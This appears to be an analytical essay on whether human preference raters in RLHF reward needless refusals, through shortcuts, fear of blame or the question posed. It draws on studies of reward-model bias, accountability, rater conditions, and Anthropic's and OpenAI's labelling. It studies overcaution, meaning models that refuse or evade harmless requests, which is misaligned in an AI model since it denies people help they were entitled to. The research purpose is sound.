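### Longer and more confident responses

Human raters tend to choose longer responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies that found this in several separate preference-labeling projects. A one-line refusal is nearly always the shorter response, so a rater who goes by length will usually pick the answer. But raters who prefer longer responses aren't necessarily saving effort, since longer answers often contain more of what the person wanted.

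The preference for longer responses may also reverse when one response is far longer than the other. *Cheems* (2025), a project to build reward models for Chinese, found that its human raters leaned toward the longer response when the difference in length was moderate but toward the shorter one when it was too large. A refusal like "I can't help with that" is far shorter than a page of instructions, so this is some of the better evidence for a shortcut that could favour refusals. The evidence is still weak because the paper describes these preferences as not very pronounced, and a short response that answers the question may appeal to raters for reasons that don't apply to a refusal.

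In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's published labels and also gave them each response's length, its toxicity, how closely it matched the prompt and whether it was a refusal. Each of these features had only a weak effect on its own. For refusals, this average could hide two strong effects that cancel out, because the dataset combines Bai and colleagues' helpfulness sessions with their red-teaming sessions. Refusals should mostly lose in the helpfulness sessions and often win in the red-teaming ones.

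Experts favour longer responses too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians, who compared answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them. The answers they chose were systematically longer. For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers scored how well different features predicted the clinicians' choices, where 0 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. Length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.588, and the clinicians' own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness scored 0.551. Whether a response refused, or told the user to seek urgent or professional help, scored 0.0002.

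The last figure is low partly because refusals were rare, at about 1.5% to 5% of responses in most of the groups the researchers examined. But rarity doesn't explain all of it. If exactly one response refused in 3% of the pairs and the refusal always lost, refusal alone would score about 0.03, which is 150 times the figure they found. Refusals therefore seem to have neither won nor lost consistently, unless they were much rarer in these comparisons or the researchers' text-matching rules often misidentified them. The high score for the first group of features doesn't show that clinicians were saving effort, because completeness is also a merit in a medical answer.

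A confident tone is a more troubling influence because it can lead raters to misjudge the facts. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had models answer the same kinds of request, with hidden instructions to be cautious, defensive and uncertain in one case and authoritative and persuasive in another. One group of crowd workers scored the responses for overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each response was. The researchers also carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves for comparison.

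The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive responses. They thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than responses in the ordinary tone, but the researchers found fewer, apparently because cautious responses were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The researchers say they can't tell which causes the other, since good answers may sound more assertive.

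This matters most for heavy hedging. One model in the experiment, Llama 2 13B Chat, had already gone through RLHF. Even without the instruction to be cautious, its response to a question about how to make sloe gin was a warning that the drink might be illegal or toxic to make at home, with no recipe. If raters treat hesitation as a sign of error, they will mark such a response down both for being unhelpful and for mistakes it doesn't contain. The finding applies less clearly to a bare refusal such as "I can't help with that", which makes no factual claims and can sound confident.

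Refusals did badly in these experiments for a simpler reason. Of the ten kinds of error in the first experiment, needless refusals lowered the overall quality score the most, much more than factual errors did. The workers scored each response separately instead of picking a winner, and every request was harmless. Still, any shortcuts they took did not keep refusals from scoring badly. On ordinary requests, the best-supported shortcuts mostly lead raters away from non-answers.

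### Raters who contradict themselves

To check label quality, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a dataset in which people score chat models' responses. They found 44 cases where someone had scored the same response to the same prompt twice and given scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that the rater probably had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases.

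In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, a user asked whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the model replied that it had no strong opinion and that judging someone's character takes careful thought. One rater scored this reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply can seem suitably balanced or merely evasive, depending on what the rater has in mind at the time. If so, a rater's view of an evasive reply can change even when their effort stays the same.

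They also studied the harm ratings in PluriHarms. They sorted the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then compared how much each rater's scores varied within a theme with how much random sets of that rater's scores varied. They counted raters as consistent if their scores varied relatively little within a theme. The more consistent half rated requests 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. In simulated panels of five raters, using only the consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 requests.

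This seems to count against the claim that careless raters favour refusals. If carelessness made raters cautious, the less consistent raters should have seen more harm, but they saw less. A rater who thinks a request is harmless has less reason to approve of a refusal.

But the 13-point gap is weak evidence about lazy raters, mainly because inconsistency doesn't necessarily mean low effort. The requests in PluriHarms deliberately range from harmless to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should score an innocent question about privacy very differently from a sinister one, and this measure would count that difference as inconsistency. Scores also have little room to vary in themes that nearly everyone rates close to 100, so high ratings and apparent consistency will tend to occur together however much effort raters make. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains the contradictions,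 since they also found them among raters who passed attention checks.

Even if the inconsistent raters were careless, guessing could explain the gap without any leaning toward leniency. Random scores between 0 and 100 average 50, so they pull a rater's average toward 50. If a rater would average 70 when careful but gives a fifth of the scores at random, that average falls to 66.

The raters also scored requests rather than responses, and they never saw a refusal. Someone who thinks a request is harmless may still prefer a refusal to a badly written answer, and someone who thinks it is harmful may prefer an answer that handles it well.

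Some of the same data suggest how a shortcut could favour refusals after all. One rater scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms" at 100 points for harm. The same rater gave 0 to a similar request in more technical language, for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing the automatic shutdown. A rater who reacts this strongly to alarming words might pick the refusal as soon as such words appear, without reading the answer. On sensitive subjects, this shortcut could make h high even if raters favour long and confident answers everywhere else. This is only a possibility, based on an extreme case.

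### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have changed how hard raters work and measured how often they choose refusals. The closest is probably in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), which tested people's decisions after easy and demanding conversations with a chatbot. The demanding version, which was longer and included arithmetic and a memory task, raised people's average rating of mental demand from 1.97 to 3.28 before they faced a choice involving the status quo. This shows that researchers can increase mental load in a realistic setting, but the participants were making their own decisions, not comparing a refusal with an answer.

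Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving the same pairs of responses to two randomly chosen groups of raters, one with plenty of time and the other with a tight limit. The pairs would need to cover some requests that the developer's policy allows and some that it forbids. If the hurried raters chose more refusals for both kinds of request, their shortcut would favour refusals, and if they chose fewer for both, it would favour answers. If they chose more refusals of allowed requests but fewer of forbidden ones, moving toward an even split in both cases, they would probably be guessing.

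## Whether approving a refusal feels safer to the rater

Premise 4 is that some raters read both responses, think the answer is better and choose the refusal anyway, because approving a refusal feels safer than approving an answer. If so, giving those raters extra time won't help.

### Three motives behind a cautious label

A rater may be sincerely worried about harm. Suppose someone asks how many tablets of a common painkiller will damage the liver. The rater thinks the person may be suicidal and chooses the refusal because they believe it is the better response. The rater may be right.

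A rater may instead fear being marked wrong. For example, a rater might find an answer about cleaning a hunting rifle accurate and harmless, but worry that a reviewer who skims the label will notice only the gun, so they choose the refusal even though they think it is worse. Unlike the decision about the painkiller, this choice is defensive.

A rater may also favor a refusal because they don't want to endorse distasteful text. For example, a novelist might ask for a speech by a racist character. The developer's policy allows it, and the speech is well written. The rater doesn't expect a reviewer to object, but still doesn't want to mark a paragraph of abuse as "better".

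All three raters give the same label, but they would respond differently to changes in the task. If they learned that nobody would check their work, the rater with the rifle question would choose the answer instead, and the others probably wouldn't. If the speech conveyed the same prejudice without slurs, the rater who disliked it might approve it. Neither change would affect the rater who was worried about the painkiller.

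### A threshold for approving an answer

A simple model shows how fear of blame could tilt labels even when raters are careful. Suppose a rater has read an answer and a refusal, and thinks there is a probability p that a reviewer would judge the answer harmful. Approving a harmful answer costs the rater C_h, which might be a lower score or less work. Approving a needless refusal costs C_o. If the refusal is needless whenever the answer is harmless, the expected costs are:

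approving the answer: p × C_h

approving the refusal: (1 − p) × C_o

The rater approves the answer only when that costs less, so p × C_h must be smaller than (1 − p) × C_o. Rearranging gives

p < C_o ÷ (C_o + C_h)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the rater approves any answer they think is probably harmless. If approving a harmful answer is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. A rater who sees a 20% chance that a reviewer will object to the rifle answer then chooses the refusal, even though they believe the answer is probably fine.

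The effect on a batch of labels can be large. Take 100 pairs, with 20 at each of five values of p:

| Chance that a reviewer judges the answer harmful | Choice when the costs are equal | Choice when C_h is nine times C_o |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Answer | Answer |
| 0.2 | Answer | Refusal |
| 0.4 | Answer | Refusal |
| 0.6 | Refusal | Refusal |
| 0.9 | Refusal | Refusal |

The rater prefers the refusal in 40 pairs when the penalties for mistakes are equal and in 80 when they are unequal. In the 40 pairs that change, the rater avoids blame for about 12 answers that a reviewer would judge harmful but also rejects about 28 that a reviewer would accept.

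The rater in this example estimates every probability correctly, so the preference for refusals does not come from carelessness, and premise 4 is separate from the argument about effort. Reading more closely helps only if it moves p toward 0 or 1. Often it can't, because the rater is unsure how someone else will interpret the policy. The disagreements in PluriHarms suggest that this kind of doubt is common on sensitive subjects.

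A low threshold can be correct. If a harmful answer does nine times as much damage as a needless refusal, the developer should want raters to use a threshold of 0.1. Labels go wrong when the rater weighs these two errors differently from the developer. If the developer considers a harmful answer only three times as bad as a needless refusal, the right threshold is 0.25, and a rater who uses 0.1 wrongly chooses the refusal whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.25.

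Checking more labels doesn't by itself change the threshold. If reviewers check a random 5% of labels instead of all of them, both expected penalties fall to a twentieth and their ratio stays the same, although a rater with so little to fear may follow their own opinion. Checking one kind of label more often than another can change the threshold. Suppose reviewers check one in ten approved answers on sensitive subjects but only one in fifty approved refusals. Even if the penalty for each mistake is the same, the expected penalty for approving a bad answer is then five times that for wrongly approving a refusal, and the threshold is about 0.17.

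A rater who finds the answer distasteful feels some discomfort, D, in approving it, whether or not anyone objects. This lowers the threshold to (C_o − D) ÷ (C_o + C_h). If C_o and C_h are both 1 and D is 0.4, the threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

Raters can also be biased toward approving answers. If reviewers penalize raters more for approving needless refusals than for approving harmful answers, the threshold rises above 0.5, and raters approve answers that they think a reviewer will probably call harmful.

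### Answering to someone else

In psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or choices to others. It can reduce bias, worsen it or make no difference, and Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to work out when each happens.

Much depends on whether people know what their audience thinks. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some expected their views to stay confidential, while others expected to justify them to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position, and others afterwards.

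People who wrote their thoughts first moved toward their audience's views when they knew what those views were. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal partner, 4.37 when they expected a conservative one, and 4.80 when their views were confidential.

People thought about the issues in a more complex way when they didn't know their partner's views. The researchers scored how many sides of an issue each person considered and how well they connected them, also from 1 to 7. People whose partner's views were unknown averaged 2.05, compared with 1.56 for people with no partner. But accountability had the opposite effect on people who wrote their thoughts after committing to a position. They averaged 1.39 when their partner's views were unknown and 1.64 with no partner, apparently because those with a partner were defending what they had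 already said.

People adopted a partner's views only if they had first written out their thoughts. The researchers had expected conformity to be a quick way of avoiding thought, but they concluded that these people had been trying to see the issue from the partner's side. Conformity can therefore take effort, which fits the idea of a careful but defensive rater.

These participants were discussing politics, so applying the results to raters is an inference. A rater with a detailed policy has a good idea of what the reviewer wants and may choose labels to match. Doing so improves the labels if the reviewer follows the policy, but biases them toward refusals if raters believe reviewers are more cautious than the policy. When the policy is vague, expecting a review might make raters think harder. Asking them to explain a label they have already given may only lead them to defend it.

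Some research on supervision is more encouraging. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews experiments that compared holding people accountable for how they decide with judging them on the result. Accountability for how they decided made people's probability estimates more accurate, among other benefits. One explanation is that people feel less anxious if a sound procedure protects them even when things turn out badly.

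Patil and colleagues warn that most of these experiments did not tell participants what the evaluators considered a good procedure. Real workplaces usually have established rules, and workers may follow them mainly to look competent. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising workers, found that accountability can lead managers to favour information acceptable to the people they answer to, even when other information is more accurate.

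The closest parallel to approving a risky answer is a study by Tetlock and Boettger (1994), *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, in which people judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. They were especially unwilling to accept a risk of side effects when the drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable for the decision. When the risk was moderate or high, accountable people were also more likely to delay the decision or pass it to someone else, even though the drug would save many more people than it would kill. They thought about the problem in more complex ways, so they do not seem to have been avoiding effort.

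Approving an answer to a sensitive request is a little like approving the new drug, because the rater endorses something that could hurt someone, while a refusal appears to leave things as they were. But one label among tens of thousands carries much less responsibility than a decision about a medicine, and the experiment can't show whether people feel the same reluctance when so little depends on their choice.

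### Blame for acting and for doing nothing

People tend to judge harm caused by an action more harshly than the same harm caused by doing nothing, a pattern called omission bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested it by repeating a 1991 experiment with 313 Mechanical Turk workers.

In one story from the 1991 experiment, John, a tennis player, has dinner with his opponent, Ivan, the night before a final. John knows that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In some versions John recommends the dressing, and in another he says nothing while Ivan orders it. Ivan gets a stomach ache in every version. Each person in the experiment read all the versions, and critics suspected that the effect depended on comparing them. Jamison and colleagues therefore showed each person only one.

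People still judged actions more harshly than omissions, rating them about 0.45 standard deviations more immoral. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who read about an action would give a harsher rating than a random person who read about an omission roughly 62% of the time. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 21 samples and found an average effect of the same size, although the plausible range was 0.14 to 0.77 and there were some signs that researchers had left weaker results unpublished. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions.

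Omission bias fits the rater's view of the model better than the rater's own choice, where it may not apply because approving a refusal and approving an answer both take a click. One response supplies information that could do harm and the other leaves it out, so the rater is judging someone else's conduct, much as the participants judged John's. Raters also see both responses side by side, as participants did in the 1991 study.

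But John says nothing because he wants Ivan to be ill, and Ivan's stomach ache is easy to picture. The harm from a needless refusal is usually an unanswered question, which a rater may not think of as harm. That could make refusals look even more innocent than John's silence, but these experiments didn't test it. The participants also attributed slightly more regret to doing nothing than to acting, so people don't see inaction as more comfortable in every respect.

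### Defensive decisions at work

Studies of managers are more useful for judging how often people knowingly choose a worse option to protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their own ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive. A defensive decision was one in which the manager protected themselves instead of choosing what was best for the organisation.

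Managers reported an average of 2.5 defensive decisions out of ten. About 80% admitted to at least one, and 17% said that at least half of their decisions had been defensive. These figures may be too low, because people tend to under-report behaviour that makes them look bad. The survey also relied on managers to pass invitations down to their subordinates, and managers with something to hide may not have done so.

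Of the examples the managers gave, 35% involved avoiding conflict and 19% involved giving in to pressure from superiors. One manager hired an internal applicant despite being fairly confident that an outside candidate would do a better job. Managers reported fewer defensive decisions in teams that tried to learn from failures instead of looking for someone to blame. The correlation was moderate (−0.31) and does not show which caused which.

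Later studies give better evidence of causes. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) tested 315 managers in an experiment using invented workplace scenarios. Managers made more defensive decisions when they felt unsafe admitting mistakes, unless their leader seemed authentic. In *Defensive Decision Making*, Marx-Fleck, Junker and colleagues (2021) found in a two-round survey that employees who felt insecure in their jobs were more likely to decide defensively. This seems relevant to raters on short contracts, although neither study included any.

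A defensive decision is not always cautious. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer give the example of an investor before the 2008 financial crisis who thinks an investment is overvalued but buys it because everyone else is buying. Similarly, a rater whose team leader complains about refusals might approve a dangerous answer to avoid blame.

### What raters face

Raters work under conditions that could encourage defensive choices. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor that rates responses for Google. Pay started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for more specialised ones. One rater's time limit per task fell from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate responses of about 500 words each. A supervisor told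 another rater to "just get the numbers done".

Another rater said that when two raters disagreed, they had to attend a meeting to settle on a rating, and the more domineering one bullied the other into changing theirs. To avoid such meetings, a rater could defensively choose the rating they expected their colleague to give. This would favour refusals only if raters expected their colleagues to be cautious.

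Raters also had reason to be unsure what reviewers wanted. Some said the guidelines changed too quickly to apply consistently. One change in 2025 allowed a model to repeat a slur if the user had typed it first. This gave raters less reason to fear approving such answers, but any who missed the change would keep rejecting them. Google says the ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so these raters' choices may not have been used as training labels.

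The same workers describe exposure to disturbing text. Rachael Sawyer took what she thought was a writing job and then, without warning, had to review violent and sexually explicit material. Raters like her have an obvious reason to dislike such text, but nobody seems to have measured whether this makes them choose refusals more often. Long exposure might instead make them harder to shock.

A survey in Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* suggests these complaints extend beyond one contractor. It covered 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task said it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. A trade union helped run the survey, and the respondents may not be typical.

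Speed can affect whether raters keep their work. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes a short period of AI training work that began with installing surveillance software on a laptop. The system calculated performance from the time spent on each task, and reassigned the task if the worker took too long. The project ended with an automated email in the middle of the night. This is one person's experience, but it shows how a rater could lose work without anyone criticising their labels.

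Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several contractors who work on ChatGPT lost their jobs for having AI do the work. The agencies that manage more than 10,000 of these contractors audit them for such shortcuts, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

The best-documented penalties are for working slowly or using AI, and neither depends on which response the rater approves. Time limits give raters a reason to save effort, but that is part of the separate argument about shortcuts. Based on research on managers, we would expect insecure work and unclear rules to lead to defensive choices, but we are still inferring that raters respond by choosing refusals.

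Some evidence suggests that the pressure on raters may even favour answers over refusals. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked instructions for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. According to one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user wants and gives helpful, accurate assistance. A rater who wants to please a reviewer using that guide would avoid approving needless refusals. Another guide tells contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns", so they can hand over some of the cases where approving an answer would feel most dangerous.

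The threshold model depends on how much more a rater loses by approving a harmful answer than by approving a needless refusal. No developer or vendor seems to have published this ratio, but vendors that grade individual labels could estimate it from their own records by comparing what happened to raters after each kind of mistake.

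## How the question put to raters can reward non-answers

If the developer asks only which response is less harmful, a needless refusal may be the correct choice, not just a poor one caused by effort or fear. Suppose someone asks how to get mould off a bathroom wall with bleach. One response explains how to dilute the bleach, open a window and keep it away from other cleaning products. The other is "I can't help with that." Someone who follows the first response might still splash bleach in their eye, while the refusal contains no instructions to follow. Even a careful rater with nothing to fear should therefore say that the refusal is less harmful.

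If we score the harm in each response, with 0 meaning none, a bare refusal usually scores 0 and an answer scores 0 or more. An answer can then at best tie with the refusal, however useful it is. The exception is when withholding an answer does harm, as when a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach.

The table shows what a careful rater would probably choose under three different questions.

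| Question | Bare refusal or good answer about bleach | Bare refusal or calm explanation of why the model won't help with a burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is less harmful? | Refusal, or a tie | Tie |
| Which response is more helpful? | Answer | Explanation |
| Which is less harmful or, if they are equally harmless, more thoughtful? | Answer, unless the rater counts its small risk as harm | Explanation |

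### Anthropic's first harmlessness labels

The best-known case is Anthropic's labelling in early 2022, when Bai and colleagues collected harmlessness labels in red-teaming sessions under the heading "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Each conversation continued from the more harmful response, so it tended to get worse. The researchers chose this design so that workers could fully explore how to trick the models, and they collected about 44,000 comparisons.

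These labels could teach a model what to avoid, but not what a good response to a harmful request looks like. If a worker asked for help with a bank robbery and saw a plan and a refusal, the refusal was labeled as better, and the conversation continued from the plan. Workers had no way to identify the best safe response, such as one that explained why the model wouldn't help and tried to talk the person out of the robbery. Bai and colleagues called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator" and said their data made it very difficult for a model to become one.

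The researchers thought that "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good score on provocative prompts. A model only has to recognise a harmful request to give that response, which is easier than learning to be helpful. Some earlier versions of their model recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure, and the researchers blamed this on pushing the harmlessness score too far in training. When someone asked a later version how to get rid of homeless people, it replied that it didn't understand the question.

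Bai and colleagues also trained some reward models only on helpfulness labels and others only on harmlessness labels, then tested each on the other kind. Both did much worse than chance (about 50%), so the kind of response that won in one set of sessions tended to lose in the other. We would expect this if the question put to raters determines the winner. But the requests also differed between the two kinds of session, and a refusal may deserve to win when the request is for a robbery plan and lose when it is for a recipe.

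Other parts of the guidance could also lead workers to favor non-answers. Anthropic's instructions for the helpfulness sessions included an example in which a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic described "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" as a good response, although less helpful than a rough estimate with a caveat, and called an invented price of $317 terrible. In a message to its regular workers about red-teaming, it also suggested treating factual mistakes, or at least confident ones, as harmful. A bare refusal contains no such mistakes, so workers who followed this advice had another reason to rate an answer as more harmful than a refusal.

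When early versions of the project asked for the less harmful response instead, workers sometimes got confused and made mistakes, because they were also supposed to provoke bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues recommended that future projects ask for the best response and give clearer instructions.

### A new instruction to evaluators

Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) reported in *Constitutional AI* that the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. Once someone had asked it something objectionable, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They concluded that workers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

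The new paper compared models trained only to be helpful with models trained to be both helpful and harmless. Workers again chose between pairs of responses, but this time the researchers told them to prefer the more nuanced, open and thoughtful response over the more evasive one if both were similarly harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores between the two kinds of model was much smaller than in the earlier paper.

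The scores were Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which the gap between two ratings reflects how often one side beats the other:

share of wins for the higher-rated model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

An invented example shows how a new instruction could narrow the gap without any change in the models. In 100 comparisons, the helpful-only model gives 50 harmful responses and 50 thoughtful, harmless ones, while the other model always gives a bare refusal. Workers choose the refusal over all 50 harmful responses. If they consider only harm, the other 50 pairs are close to ties, and they might choose the refusal in 30 of them. The refusing model then wins 80 comparisons, a gap of about 241 points. If the new instruction reduces those 30 choices to 10, the refusing model wins 60 and the gap falls to about 70 points.

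Bai and colleagues likewise believed that penalising evasiveness had raised the scores of the helpful-only models and lowered those of the others. But they had made other changes since the earlier paper. They ran the new tests with workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, instead of Mechanical Turk and Upwork, and they retrained the models, starting from improved base models and leaving out a preparatory step. Any of these changes could have affected the gap, and they did not test the old and new instructions side by side.

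Another result from the same paper comes from a single training run, so a change of workforce or base model between the two papers can't explain it. The harmlessness rating of the model trained on both goals fell late in training, even though a separate measure, based on how successfully workers thought they had provoked harmful behaviour, showed that the model was becoming less harmful. The researchers suspect that the model was becoming more evasive and that the evaluators were marking it down for this, as instructed. However, the separate measure covered only 64 hand-picked prompts, and the researchers warn that it may not be well calibrated.

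The new instruction applied only to these tests. The researchers still trained the comparison models on the old harmlessness labels, so the results can't show whether labels collected under the new instruction would have produced a less evasive model.

It is also unclear which feature of the old task caused the problem. Bai and colleagues say in the main text that they had asked workers to choose the more harmless response, but they add in a footnote that asking for the more harmful one may have caused the evasiveness. Either question could favour refusals, because few responses are more harmless than a refusal, and asking for the more harmful response leaves the model with few examples of how to respond well.

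### A similar question without the evasion

The main model in *Constitutional AI* complicates this explanation. The researchers trained it with harmlessness labels from another AI model instead of from humans. For each pair of responses, the labeling model followed one of 16 written principles. One principle was to choose the "less harmful" response, based on what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to say. Bai and colleagues found that the resulting model was virtually never evasive, which suggests that asking for the less harmful response does not always reward refusals.

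This could be evidence that effort or fear pushes human raters toward non-answers, since an AI judge has no shift to finish or supervisor to please. But the wording of the principles offers simpler explanations. The second part of the principle works against bare refusals, because a friendly person doesn't usually say "I can't answer that" and stop. The researchers also reworded some principles to discourage overreactions and accusations.

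The responses being compared also mattered. They came from a model that the researchers had already trained on carefully revised responses, few of them evasive, so the AI judge probably saw few bare refusals to reward. The earlier assistant's evasiveness probably depended on how often refusals appeared in the pairs, as well as on the question put to raters.

### A controlled experiment on task design

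*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled experiment, which the Anthropic case lacks, though on a different task. The researchers recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts.

| Layout | Labels marking offensive language | Labels marking hate speech |
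|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| For each tweet, hate speech and then offensive language | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| For each tweet, offensive language and then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Changing only the layout shifted the share of offensive labels by up to 7.4 percentage points and of hate speech labels by up to 6.7. Kern and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

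The layouts also affected models trained on the labels. Kern and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, separately on the labels from each layout. The models trained on one-screen labels were the least accurate at recognising offensive language. They averaged 77.2% on test labels from all five layouts, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. Their predictions also differed most from those of the other models. For hate speech, accuracy varied less, from 68.1% to 70.4%, and the one-screen models were not the least accurate.

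Some of these effects may come from effort. The one-screen layout, which needs the fewest clicks, produced the lowest rates of both labels. When annotators went through the whole batch twice, they marked fewer tweets for whichever label came second, and the researchers suggest that fatigue may have made some of the later labels worse. Task design can therefore affect labels by changing how much work each answer takes as well as what counts as a correct answer.

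Annotators in the experiment judged single tweets rather than choosing between a refusal and an answer. The results show that changing the layout can shift labels by several points even when the texts and definitions stay the same, but not whether such shifts would favour refusals. Kern and colleagues note that survey questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording than questions about facts. Rating the harmfulness of a response probably involves both opinion and fact.

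### What OpenAI told its labellers

Developers sometimes ask for refusals directly. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described instructing contractors to reward refusals of certain kinds of request. It also reported that the model sometimes behaved badly on requests for which the instructions to labellers were "underspecified". An early version also refused innocuous requests and hedged too much, though OpenAI did not directly blame the instructions for this.

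In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI argue that annotators fall back on personal biases when instructions leave gaps, which can make a model overly cautious or judgemental. In one of their experiments, some annotators rating responses to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave an American suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries.

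Another of their experiments shows that a gap in the instructions can lead to refusals even when every label is right. The annotators had labelled similar requests for several months and had detailed guidelines. For each request, they generated four responses with a model and rated each from 1 to 7. If the policy required a refusal, a perfect refusal got 7 and a response with forbidden content got 1. The first model trained on these ratings refused every allowed request in the researchers' test set.

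Mu and colleagues traced this to the choice of responses. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses but hadn't specified how often the responses to an allowed request should include a refusal to mark down. Only a third of these sets included one. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones. To correct this, the researchers replaced one of the weaker responses to each allowed request with a refusal from a list of about 50 they had compiled by hand.

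The corrected model still refused too much, despite detailed guidelines and a better balance of examples. When members of the research team judged its responses, they found it had refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered, compared with 2% for a model trained only on helpfulness. The extra caution did bring some safety, as the corrected model produced no unsafe content in this test, while about 6% of the helpful-only model's responses were unsafe.

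### Marking down bare refusals

A developer can also write guidance that gives bare refusals low marks. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this in a prompt for an AI judge that compared responses to questions about images. The judge scored harmlessness from −3 to 3 and had to give 0 to any refusal without an explanation or useful guidance. A refusal with a brief reason could get 1, while 2 and 3 required detailed reasoning against the harm. On a separate helpfulness scale from 0 to 3, a bare refusal also got 0.

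Under these rules, a bare refusal ranks above a harmful response but below one that discourages harm. In one of the paper's examples, someone asks how to manipulate colleagues without anyone noticing. "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that" ranks lower on safety than a response that calls manipulation unethical and suggests honest ways to influence people. Ji and colleagues wrote the prompt for an AI, so it shows what a developer can ask for but not how well human raters would follow it.

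The guidance describes harmlessness scores above 0 in terms of discouraging or reducing harm, so a straightforward answer about cleaning with bleach has no obvious place on that scale. A needless refusal with a long, considerate explanation might score higher on harmlessness and lose points only on helpfulness.

Anthropic's later instruction, to prefer the thoughtful response only if both were similarly harmless, has a similar limit. A worker who saw a slight risk in the bleach answer could still choose a refusal, especially one with an explanation. Both sets of guidance make raters less likely to choose a bare refusal over an explained one, but they don't ensure that raters choose a good answer over a needless refusal. To do that, raters also need to know which requests the model should answer and how much risk to accept.

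### What is left for effort and fear

Anthropic's early harmlessness labels came from red-teaming sessions in which workers were supposed to click on the harmful response, which marked it as the worse one. Workers had no reason to play safe by avoiding that response, so fear of approving something harmful is a poor explanation for the labels.

To save effort, a worker shown a refusal and another response could have assumed that the other response was more harmful and chosen it without reading it. Workers also had a reason to choose the response that engaged with the request, because the conversation continued from their choice and a refusal would make it harder to provoke the model further. Both behaviors usually produce the same label as an honest answer to the question, so the labels alone can't show how many workers chose this way. These behaviors would matter most when the other response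 was thoughtful and harmless, because a careful worker might have judged it no more harmful than the refusal.

Caution among annotators is harder to rule out in the OpenAI experiment, since the model still refused too much after the researchers gave detailed guidance and corrected the balance of examples. People also judged that the model should answer 2,679 of the 5,871 training requests, slightly fewer than the 2,855 identified by an automatic system. The annotators may have been a little too cautious, or the automatic system too lenient. The excess refusals could also have come from how the model learned from the labels. Mu and colleagues did not measure how hard the annotators worked or whether they worried about blame.

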